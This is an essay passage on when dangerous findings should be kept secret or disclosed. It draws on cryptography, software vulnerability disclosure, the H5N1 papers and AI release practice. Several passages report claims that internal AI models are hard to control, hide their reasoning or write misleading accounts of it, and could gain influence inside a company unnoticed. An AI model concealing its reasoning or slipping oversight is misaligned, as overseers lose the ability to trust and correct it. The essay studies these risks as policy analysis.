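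Stix and colleagues had explained the danger at greater length that April in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. A company could use its best model to automate AI research and build a better one without outsiders seeing any sign of the progress. A model with harmful goals might gain access and influence inside the company before anyone noticed, or a few executives might gain enormous power with nobody to restrain them. The report recommended that companies apply their safety frameworks before using a model internally, not just before releasing it, and that they share some information with governments.

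By August 2026, Anthropic had described an unreleased model, Model 2, that was noticeably better at many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Its staff used Model 2 heavily, alongside Mythos 5, for work such as coding. Anthropic said it routinely trained exploratory models that it did not intend to release. It also raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low".

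Anthropic told the public that Model 2 existed and that the company now considered the risk higher. This is much better than the silence at Sverdlovsk. But readers could not use the model themselves, so they had to rely on the company's description.

Safeguards can also differ between a public model and the version used inside the company. At a briefing reported in *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said that models inside AI companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that published evaluations might not represent how the companies used the models. He thought missing safeguards might have contributed to recent security incidents but did not name any. OpenAI and Anthropic have each acknowledged running models without some of their usual protections during tests in which the models broke into other companies' systems.

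The most alarming claims appeared in November in Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which cited more than two dozen unnamed sources who knew about debates inside the companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and some people thought the companies should stop training new ones. The table separates these claims from ones that rest on named people or companies.

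| Claim | Who says so |
|---|---|
| Anthropic uses an unreleased model heavily inside the company | Anthropic |
| OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off in a test that led to a break-in | OpenAI |
| AI development is quickly becoming too fast to keep safe | Anthropic's alignment lead, in a public post |
| Many employees think the strongest internal models are unsafe to release | Unnamed sources |
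| These models are difficult or impossible to control in internal tests | Unnamed sources |
| The most advanced models hide their reasoning or write misleading accounts of it | Unnamed sources |
| Executives have lost touch with how serious the risks are | Unnamed employees |

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story and make it unlikely that one disgruntled employee invented the worry, but they do not show how common the worry is. Some sources were outside the companies, people who were worried may have been more willing to talk, and nobody surveyed the staff. Outsiders with access could test the claim that models hide their reasoning, and an anonymous description is a poor substitute for the results of such tests.

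The companies did not dismiss the problem. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI had already slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of danger in OpenAI's own framework. Anthropic said that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

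Some people Mills spoke to want companies to keep their strongest models internal and give customers access only through more limited products. This could keep a dangerous model from criminals, but the employees who use it and any outside systems it can reach would still be exposed to its mistakes. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged this: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Independent researchers would also have more trouble finding those mistakes, so the company would need people inside who understood the model well and had the authority to stop its use.

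## What did cryptography and software security learn about secrecy?

Many of the secrets in weapons programmes were designs, but cryptographers decided long ago that hiding a cipher's design is a poor way to protect it. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist working in France, set out six requirements for a military cipher. One was that the system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Only the key, a short piece of information that users choose and can change, has to stay secret. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "The enemy knows the system being used".

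An army can replace a stolen key in minutes, but replacing a stolen design means re-equipping everyone who uses it. Cryptographers can also calculate how much protection a key gives. A key of n binary digits has 2^n possible values, so each extra digit doubles the work of trying them all, and 128 digits give about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. They can't calculate the protection a secret design gives, because a clerk could sell it at any time.

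Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that concealing the design of an already strong system may slow an attacker down. But they object to relying on concealment, because it gives a false sense of safety and keeps away the people who might have found the faults.

### What the codebreakers kept to themselves

Intelligence agencies have tested the alternative for decades, with mixed results.

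Public-key cryptography lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. The recipient publishes one key for locking messages and keeps another for unlocking them. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ classified the work and made little use of it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in the United States in 1976, and a team at MIT announced essentially Cocks's method the next year. GCHQ acknowledged its own discovery only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Its staff had kept the secret well, but outsiders still found essentially the same method about four years after Cocks did.

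The best example in favor of secrecy is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ. The US government published it in 1977. Anyone could read the design, but IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen certain tables of numbers in it. Critics suspected a backdoor, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages. Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new attack on ciphers and found that DES resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith of IBM explained in 1994 that his team had known of the attack since 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it. After talking to the NSA, they had kept the attack secret because it threatened many other ciphers.

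For about sixteen years, secrecy kept a dangerous technique from spreading, and DES users were protected against it without knowing. Ciphers designed elsewhere lacked that protection, and the same attack broke FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. The critics of DES were also right about the weakness they could see, its key length. Diffie and Hellman warned in 1977 that its 56-bit keys were too short, and in 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for under $250,000 that found one in 56 hours.

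In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would use a secret NSA cipher to encrypt telephone calls but let authorised government agents unscramble them. Five outside experts examined the cipher at the government's invitation and found no significant risk. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a device based on the same system and found that users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. The flaw was in the system built around the cipher. The cipher itself was fairly sound, and when the NSA released it in 1998, researchers soon broke a slightly weakened version but not the full one.

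A worse case was Dual_EC_DRBG, which generated the random numbers that encryption needs. The American standards agency NIST approved it in 2006 with the NSA's backing. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that whoever had chosen its constants could have kept a secret that made its output predictable. NIST continued to approve it until 2013, when newspapers reported on documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, treats the backdoor as fact. The NSA has not confirmed it, but few cryptographers doubt it. In 2015 the equipment maker Juniper discovered that intruders had altered its software, and researchers later found that the intruders had swapped in a constant of their own, which let them exploit the same weakness.

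GCHQ's silence did little harm or good, and Clipper and Dual_EC_DRBG are both evidence against secret design. DES is evidence for secrecy, but IBM hid a method of attacking ciphers, not the cipher itself, which was public, as Kerckhoffs recommended.

### HAWK and the unexplained seeds

Two results from 2026 test these lessons. One concerns a design that its makers published to invite criticism, and the other concerns numbers that nobody would explain.

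HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent a message. Its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers and entered it in a NIST competition that requires public designs. It had reached the third round after two years of expert review when one Anthropic researcher used Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had not released to the public, to look for weaknesses in it. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find an attack that halves HAWK's effective key strength. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but doubling the keys to restore the lost strength would remove much of the scheme's appeal.

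Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published on 28 July, while HAWK was still a candidate in the competition (The Hacker News, 2026). The designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). No product used HAWK, so nobody had to replace anything.

Publication led to the flaw's discovery, though not quite in the way its supporters usually describe, because human readers had missed it for two years. NIST's reviewers knew that their understanding was incomplete. In *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), on the agency's public mailing list, John Mattsson quoted its report as calling a more complete understanding a primary challenge for HAWK. Because the design was public, a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography but had a better tool could examine it without the designers'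 permission. If HAWK had been secret, a government that adopted it might have learned of the flaw from an enemy with $100,000 to spend.

The second result concerns the elliptic curves that NIST adopted in 2000, which help secure much of the web. Each curve comes from a "seed", an arbitrary number that a hash function scrambles to produce part of the curve's definition. This was supposed to show that nobody had chosen a curve because it was weak. But someone could try seeds until one produced a weak curve. The NSA had supplied the seeds without saying where it got them, which looked more suspicious after the Dual_EC_DRBG affair.

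Outsiders tried to find out where the seeds came from. In 2019 Steve Weis filed a public records request, archived in MuckRock's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*, and NIST replied that it had no relevant documents. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, offered a bounty for the answer. The best lead was a recollection from Jerry Solinas of the NSA that the seeds came from a joke phrase, perhaps "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". People searched for the phrase for years.

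As Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explains, the seeds came from timestamps, not a phrase. Someone had started an ordinary random number generator from the computer's clock. An internal Claude model worked this out in under half an hour, and Valsorda reproduced the result. The timestamp origin makes a backdoor much less plausible, because a clock offers far fewer starting points to choose from than the 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds.

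The NSA apparently had nothing to hide about the seeds, but its silence still somewhat reduced trust in the standard for 26 years. A short note in 2000 describing the generator would have let anyone check them. By the time people wanted an explanation, even Solinas misremembered the story. An institution that withholds harmless details can lose the ability to show later that they were harmless.

### Telling the maker first

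Cryptographers can discard a candidate like HAWK, but millions of people may already be using a piece of software when someone finds a flaw in it. Publishing the flaw at once would tell criminals about it before anyone could fix it. Most researchers therefore follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker and sets or agrees on a deadline. The maker writes and distributes a patch, and the finder then publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days.

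Supporters of full disclosure, which means publishing everything about a flaw immediately, distrust the private stage. In the 1990s many of them shared flaws on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, partly because software makers had ignored private reports or threatened the people who sent them. They argue that criminals may already be using a flaw before anyone announces it. They also argue that customers who hear about a flaw can at least switch the product off, and that embarrassment makes companies work faster. Ashish Arora and colleagues found evidence for this last point in 2010, when they reported that disclosure made a software maker about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

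The usual reply is that most customers can't repair software themselves, while a published attack may need little skill to use. A firm deadline keeps most of the pressure on the maker without giving criminals a head start. Without a deadline, coordinated disclosure can turn into the indefinite silence its critics complain about.

### The PHP leak

An emergency in October 2026 tested both positions. Security researchers, helped by OpenAI and Google models, had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) dates the report of the more serious flaw to 27 August. PHP's developers began work on a proposed fix in September and finished it on 18 October, after changing 390 files. They planned to release it on Thursday 22 October.

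News of the flaws leaked on Tuesday in an anonymous post on a technology forum. The post disappeared quickly, but screenshots had already spread, and a security company then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP released the patches on Wednesday, a day earlier than planned.

People learned of the danger from the leak but got no reliable advice on what to do. Daubois found that the rumours were right about the severity of the danger but wrong about most details. The most widely repeated advice applied only to the other flaw, and none of the articles he read mentioned the first-choice temporary protection in the official notice. Even after the release, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all and where to get the fix, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

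Some people think the secrecy had failed earlier. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports attempted attacks from 17 October. The software supplier Chainguard sent fixes to its customers before the agreed date, and its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, cited such reports as the reason. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, disputes the reports and argues that Chainguard was wrong to send the fixes early. If Lorenc was right about the attacks, waiting protected fewer people than the organisers believed. But shipping a fix early is also risky, because experts can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, much as Soviet readers compared the two editions of the Smyth Report.

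Advocates of full disclosure have a better argument in the maintainers' own record. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small group of maintainers had known of the bug for two years. They may not have realized that an attacker could use it to take over a server, but a public report in 2024 might have reached someone who did.

Even so, the embargo seems to have mostly worked. It held for nearly eight weeks, and when it broke the patch was ready. Full disclosure in August would have made the danger public nearly eight weeks before operators had a patch. The embargo did not prevent attacks afterwards. Arghire reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out, and that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. Accounts of the damage differ. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain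 elusive* (2026) described successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers but no mass exploitation by 26 October, while Ferreira wrote in early November that the exploit was ravaging servers.

### Giving defenders the tool first

Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview. It announced the model in April 2026 and reported that the model could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software it was given. Ordinary coordinated disclosure deals with one flaw at a time, which is of little use if anyone can buy a tool that finds thousands. Anthropic therefore kept the model off general sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about a dozen large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and around forty others that maintain important software. It published only hashes of its reports on flaws that nobody had yet patched.

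*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), from a cryptographer's blog, still described Mythos as unreleased at the end of July, so the partners had at least a three-month head start over Anthropic's ordinary customers. Their lead over everyone else was probably shorter, since researchers using other companies' models had found the PHP flaws by late August. Nobody can say how many attacks the delay prevented. Organisations that run vulnerable software but don't write it had no early access and had to wait for the partners' patches. That is reasonable for a hospital that uses Microsoft products, but less so for one with its own software.

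Finding flaws faster doesn't help much if people can't fix them fast enough. Mythos took about a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that the improved attack was correct. Defenders have to check reports like this, write fixes and get people to install them, whereas an attacker can try each idea and keep the ones that work.

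### Does the lesson carry over to AI?

Hall and colleagues think AI developers are repeating arguments that security researchers settled through long and sometimes painful experience. They draw three parallels.

Security engineers write down which threats a system should withstand and which it shouldn't be expected to. AI developers write more about the threats their systems should withstand than about the ones they shouldn't be expected to. A useful model description would let a reader who thinks of a new danger look up whether the developer had considered it.

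The second parallel is outside criticism. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid or discourage tests that would reveal faults, and developers have told some researchers to redact findings. Software companies once behaved much the same way, and many now pay people to report flaws. Finally, most people who depend on encryption will never understand it, but they benefit because experts can examine it. Hall and colleagues expect people to benefit from expert examination of AI too, especially where they can't opt out of its decisions.

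Their case rests mainly on the field's shared experience, much of which, they admit, is folklore rather than written evidence. The case is still persuasive for faults that a developer can fix. They note that growing transparency has not crippled the security industry, which weakens the claim that it would ruin AI companies. However, a security company may give away much less of its advantage by publishing a design than an AI company would.

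Kerckhoffs's principle also has to be adapted for AI. A developer's safeguards are like a cipher's design and should work even if attackers know how they operate. The questions in a private safety test are more like a key. Publishing them would let developers train their models to pass, a problem Hall and colleagues discuss, but a tester can replace them if they leak. Model weights have to stay secret like a key, but training a new model does not make a stolen one useless.

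### Flaws without a quick patch

PHP's developers could remove the cause of a flaw and send everyone corrected code. A way around a model's safeguards is often harder to fix, because further training may block one wording and leave many others. A company that hosts its own model can add a filter for all its customers at once, which is faster than waiting for millions of website operators to install an update. Nobody can do this for open weights that people have already downloaded. If no fix is coming, publishing the details, which is the last step of coordinated disclosure, mostly helps attackers. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that biosecurity, where fixes are also difficult and scientists have sometimes removed methods from papers, would be a better model for AI.

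Hall and colleagues are less convincing on misuse. They compare AI with encrypted messaging, which criminals use but which also protects dissidents and journalists. But encryption mainly protects its users, while a model that finds software flaws can help its users attack others. Hall and colleagues do say that the right answer depends on context.

Some flaws in cryptography also lack quick patches. In its July post, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model broke a cipher in current use. A version of that question came up within five months. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI and Anthropic advance own cryptography deadlines after finding math weaknesses* (2026). They had reported the findings privately. Three days before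 the announcement, the NSA had told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant (post-quantum) cryptography.

The companies have not named the affected algorithms, but according to CircleID's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Cryptographic Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing*, they consider NIST's post-quantum standards unaffected. They restricted access to the research and moved their own switch, previously several years away, up to 2027. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, quotes their explanation: "AI is advancing quickly, and American labs are not the only research labs".

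This is a sensible way to warn people, because they can follow the advice to change methods without knowing how the old ones fail. It is less useful for correcting errors. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that the companies also said there was no immediate threat to the public, but outsiders can't judge that reassurance without knowing which algorithms are involved. A proof like the one Google published for its quantum circuits might let outsiders check the finding without learning the method. The announcement may also prompt other laboratories to start searching, as the Navier–Stokes rumour did.

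There is also no obvious date for publishing the rest. Project Zero's 90-day deadline suits a company that can patch its own product, but the United States had been planning to take until 2035 to retire its older public-key methods.

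## Can dangerous findings be given only to those who need them?

A researcher who finds a flaw in PHP can first tell the people who maintain it, and they can send users a patch. When a biologist discovers how a virus could become more dangerous, public health laboratories, vaccine makers and the people who track outbreaks in dozens of countries might all need the details, and none of them can fix the problem for everyone. Biologists have argued about what to do with such findings since the 1970s.

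### What scientists agreed at Asilomar

In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Nobody knew whether the resulting microbes could escape and cause disease. In February 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to resume.

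Scientists at the Asilomar conference concluded that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead if laboratories contained it, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* describes four levels, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to isolated rooms behind airlocks. For riskier work, scientists would also use bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. They put off a few kinds of experiment, including some with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, because no existing laboratory seemed safe enough.

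The participants did not restrict publication, and they agreed to share the safer bacteria freely with any interested researcher. They also expected lead scientists to explain the hazards to laboratory staff before work began, which nobody had done for the workers handling uranium solutions at Oak Ridge.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then wrote guidelines that bound every institution it funded, and private companies followed them voluntarily. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) judge in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the fears of monstrous microbes were greatly overstated. NIH relaxed some of the rules as scientists learned more about the risks, and open publication presumably made that learning easier.

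But the scientists at Asilomar mainly feared accidents. Airlocks do nothing to stop a reader from deliberately repeating a published experiment somewhere else.

### The H5N1 papers

The bird flu virus H5N1 began infecting people in 1997. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012) reports that the World Health Organization had confirmed 604 cases and 357 deaths by May 2012. Nearly all the victims had caught it from poultry, and scientists did not know whether it could ever spread easily between people.

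In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, found that altered versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The findings were dual-use, meaning they could help people prevent harm or cause it deliberately. Health officials could take the conclusion as a warning that a pandemic was possible, but the methods might help someone start one. NIH did not recognise this danger until the teams submitted their papers.

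The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In late 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Its members explained in *Adaptations of avian flu virus are a cause for concern* (2012) that they feared a pandemic deadlier than the one in 1918. They also urged the government to find a way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them.

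NSABB could only advise. Its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) records that the journals' editors agreed to consider redaction only if flu researchers and surveillance teams worldwide could still get the full results.

In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on experiments that would make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. It eventually lasted a year (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Meanwhile, officials tried to design the sharing system.

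### Why nobody could share the details selectively

*The Fight over Flu*, a comment in *Nature* that January, asked who would decide which scientists saw the details, and who would stop them from passing them on. Gottron and Shea add that a recipient might publish new research that revealed the secret part. Scientists also discuss unfinished work at seminars and conferences, so others may learn some of it before any official sees it.

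American law made selective sharing harder. NIH's director told the board that it had no authority to redact the papers. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the public can generally request unclassified documents that the government holds, so an agency that stored the missing pages might have had to release them. Export controls could also apply to redacted material, so once a passage was removed, scientists might have needed a licence to send it to a health laboratory in a country where H5N1 was killing people.

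Those countries had their own reasons to object. Under a 2011 agreement, countries that supplied flu samples were supposed to share in the benefits of research on them. Some might have stopped sending samples if the results became secret. In February 2012, flu and public health experts at a WHO meeting called the practical problems of limited access "insurmountable". They also thought that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out the redacted details, because the methods weren't new. Critics said that WHO had invited so many flu virologists that the outcome was predictable.

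In March the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and reversed itself. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's in full, and by 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some clarifications. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought that the revised papers did not seem to offer a quick route to misuse, that the data might help surveillance teams spot dangerous strains, and that withholding the data could damage international cooperation. The minority thought that Fouchier's data could be misused directly, and that surveillance was too poor to benefit from it soon.

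Ken Berns, a board member, gave another reason for the reversal in *One Study, Two Paths*: "they found out they couldn't make redaction work". No agency was willing to run the system. The board had received new information, including a classified briefing, but it had also lost the option it originally wanted, so the reversal is rather weak evidence that the papers were safe.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. *Nature*'s editors said they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access in future, but the editor of *Science* still favoured an international sharing system. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reports that Michael Osterholm, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the board had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript". There is no public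 evidence that anyone has used either paper to do harm.

The government then focused on reviewing research earlier. A policy announced in March 2012 required agencies to check work on 15 dangerous microbes and toxins for possible misuse, ideally before funding it. NIH looked at 785 existing projects and flagged ten. This review resembles Asilomar's approach of controlling experiments, but it doesn't catch research that produces a dangerous result unexpectedly. It also covers only government-funded work, a gap that Epstein notes remains in the 2024 version. The policy allowed agencies to ask for voluntary redactions, but by June 2017 none had reported doing so.

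In November 2012 the board described four features that might justify restricting a flu paper:

- The research produces a virus that could do substantial harm.
- The harm could happen soon.
- Vaccines, drugs and other defences are inadequate.
- Misusing the work would take little extra information, and only skills and materials that are easy to get.

The third feature gives an embargo a purpose, because the board suggested that authors might wait to publish until a defence was widely available. The Corson panel asked in 1982 whether an adversary could get the same knowledge elsewhere, which is a better test of whether waiting would achieve anything.

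### A warning before the danger exists

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror life, which nobody yet knows how to make. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium, which could then spread through people, animals and plants.

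The scientists thought making a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. They recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for the work. Some of them, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had themselves been working towards mirror cells.

Fouchier and Kawaoka had finished their experiments before the board reviewed them, so the only remaining question was who could read the methods. The mirror life group could warn everybody without revealing how to make mirror life, because nobody knew how. Their warning may give somebody the idea of trying, but that person would still face years of difficult research.

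Scientists also give up fairly little by leaving mirror bacteria alone, because they can study mirror-image molecules as possible drugs without making a whole organism. The chain-reaction research that Leo Szilard tried to restrain in 1935, by contrast, promised a new source of power. Early warnings are likely to meet more resistance when the dangerous technology is also valuable.

### The unilateralist's curse

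Even if most scientists agree to hold something back, one group can publish it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Suppose that ten groups each make the same dangerous discovery, that publishing it would be a mistake, and that each group independently has a 5% chance of misjudging this and publishing. The chance that at least one does is:

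1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

With twenty groups it rises to 64%. The same formula showed how extra readers help to catch an error, since only one of them has to spot it. Adding people hurts when a single mistake by any of them is enough to cause harm.

In this example, the group that publishes is the one that most underestimates the danger, though nobody is malicious or even unusually careless. In 2018 a journal published a paper on making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA, despite warnings from microbiologists that it might help someone recreate smallpox. Other journals had rejected the paper, but it needed only one to accept it.

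Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that a group in this position should give weight to the judgement of the others, for example by discussing the decision or taking a vote. If publication required at least six of the ten groups to agree, the chance of a mistake would fall to about three in a million. That figure holds only if the groups err independently, which is unrealistic when everyone has read the same evidence. If all ten groups always erred together, the chance would be 5% with or without a vote.

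Giving every group a veto creates the opposite problem. Suppose a finding should be published, and each of ten groups has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting. If any one of them can block publication, the chance that the finding stays secret is also 40%. Some may object for bad reasons, like the American officials who hid the plutonium injections because they feared lawsuits.

One argument for accepting the second kind of mistake is that it is easier to undo. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues) points out that researchers can publish a withheld finding later but can't take back a published one. However, publishing later doesn't always undo the harm from withholding. If a pandemic had begun while surveillance teams lacked the H5N1 data, releasing the data afterwards would not have restored the lost time. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible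 Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) also warns that strict caution could block useful technology indefinitely, since nobody can foresee every misuse.

A majority vote guards against both mistakes better than a veto does, but the groups have to know what they are voting on. They would need a safe way to share the finding with one another, which American officials failed to build in 2012.

### AI researchers try holding back

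In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. The company worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it released only a small version, with 117 million parameters (the learned numbers in the model). In May it released one with 345 million and offered larger versions to selected partners working on defences.

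Some critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". But the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI also held back the largest version of a similar model, partly because of OpenAI's argument. Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, reproduced the full GPT-2 and then decided not to release it. In August, however, two graduate students from Brown University released their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

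OpenAI withheld its model for nine months, but anyone willing to use the students' copy had to wait only six. The delay probably prevented little harm, since none became obvious after the release. But it gave researchers practice at a time when mistakes had minor consequences.

Crootof anticipated that companies might use safety as a pretext for keeping commercial secrets. She answered that a developer can still describe what a model does and explain why it is withholding the rest, so that others can judge the stated reason. OpenAI did this reasonably well with GPT-2. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it cited both safety and competition, which makes the safety reason much harder to judge.

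The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and campaigners, tried to turn such experiments into common rules. Its suggestions included releasing work in stages, fixing a release date in advance, and holding back until another group is about to publish something similar. It also recognised why software-style disclosure might fail. For example, nobody can patch the human visual system against fake video, so a researcher who learns how to make such videos has no obvious person to notify.

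The Partnership listed risks for a researcher who delays or withholds part of a finding. A competitor might launch the same system during the delay, or a student might reconstruct the secret from the published parts, much as Schrottenloher later did with Google's quantum circuits. The researcher might also lose credit for the discovery. To protect credit, Wasil and colleagues propose private, time-stamped records, a return to the sealed notes of the seventeenth-century academies.

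These norms were voluntary and had modest effects. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring authors to discuss the social impact of their work, but the next year it made the requirement part of a checklist. AI companies did become more secretive soon afterwards, but mainly after ChatGPT showed how valuable their research was.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had published Katja Grace's study of Szilard in 2015, went further. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most new results private and publish only when it had a specific reason to. It wanted to avoid helping others build dangerous AI, and to let its researchers think without first working out whether each idea was safe to share. Two years later MIRI said that the main research programme behind this policy had largely failed. Because the work is private, outsiders can't tell whether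 their criticism would have exposed the problems sooner or whether the ideas were simply bad.

### Who gains more from publication?

In 2020 Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, AI governance researchers at Oxford, proposed a test for deciding whether to publish AI research that someone might misuse. It compares how much publication would help attackers with how much it would help defenders.

How much a disclosure helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they have the skill to use it. Defenders also need knowledge and skill, but a defence has to be possible and people have to adopt it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing software flaws often favours defenders because a patch can remove the flaw, but that AI researchers can't assume publication has the same effect in their own field.

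The test helps explain why the H5N1 papers were such a hard case. Few attackers had the skill to use them, but defenders could not quickly vaccinate the world. The test gives a clearer answer for mirror life, because nobody can yet use the idea to attack and funders can act on the warning immediately.

Its weakness is that people have to guess most of the inputs. The 18 voting members of the board saw the same papers and heard the same briefings, but a third still disagreed with the rest about Fouchier's paper. The answer can also change after publication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies suggesting that AI systems can give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, though it calls for larger studies to confirm this. A paper that only a few specialists could misuse in 2012 may become more dangerous as AI gives other people some of their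 skills.

### Using a model without possessing it

OpenAI launched GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in 2020 without releasing its weights. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and got the model's answers back. Shevlane later called this approach structured access. The developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model through a service, so the developer can check who they are, limit what they do, record their requests and cut them off.

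Letting customers use a model without giving them its weights avoids part of the problem that defeated redaction in 2012. A flu scientist who received the missing pages could have copied them for a colleague, but a customer who never has the weights can't pass them on. The developer can also withdraw access later, which it couldn't do with a published paper. Anthropic used the same approach when it gave selected organisations early access to Mythos.

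Under structured access, someone must still decide who can use the model. Structured access also doesn't control what customers do with the model's answers. If a model explains how to do something dangerous, the customer, like Fouchier, can share that finding or keep it secret. Customers can also train a rival model on the answers, as the dispute over distillation showed.

Access through a service may be too limited for outside scientists to check a model properly. In May 2024 Google DeepMind published a paper on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures and interactions of biological molecules, but let others use the model only through a website with a daily limit. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter complaining that they could not test the paper's claims properly. In November the company released the code and offered the weights to academics on request. By about that time,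 other groups had released similar models. DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs, so outsiders again could not easily tell whether the restrictions were for safety or commercial advantage.

Recent work on biology treats restricted access as useful but incomplete. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British AI regulation, discusses a proposal to identify the riskiest biological design tools and allow only researchers with relevant expertise to use them without restriction. It adds that Britain may also need to prepare for many people having such tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists access limits alongside other safeguards, such as leaving dangerous data out of training and screening both the requests made to a model and the genetic sequences it produces.

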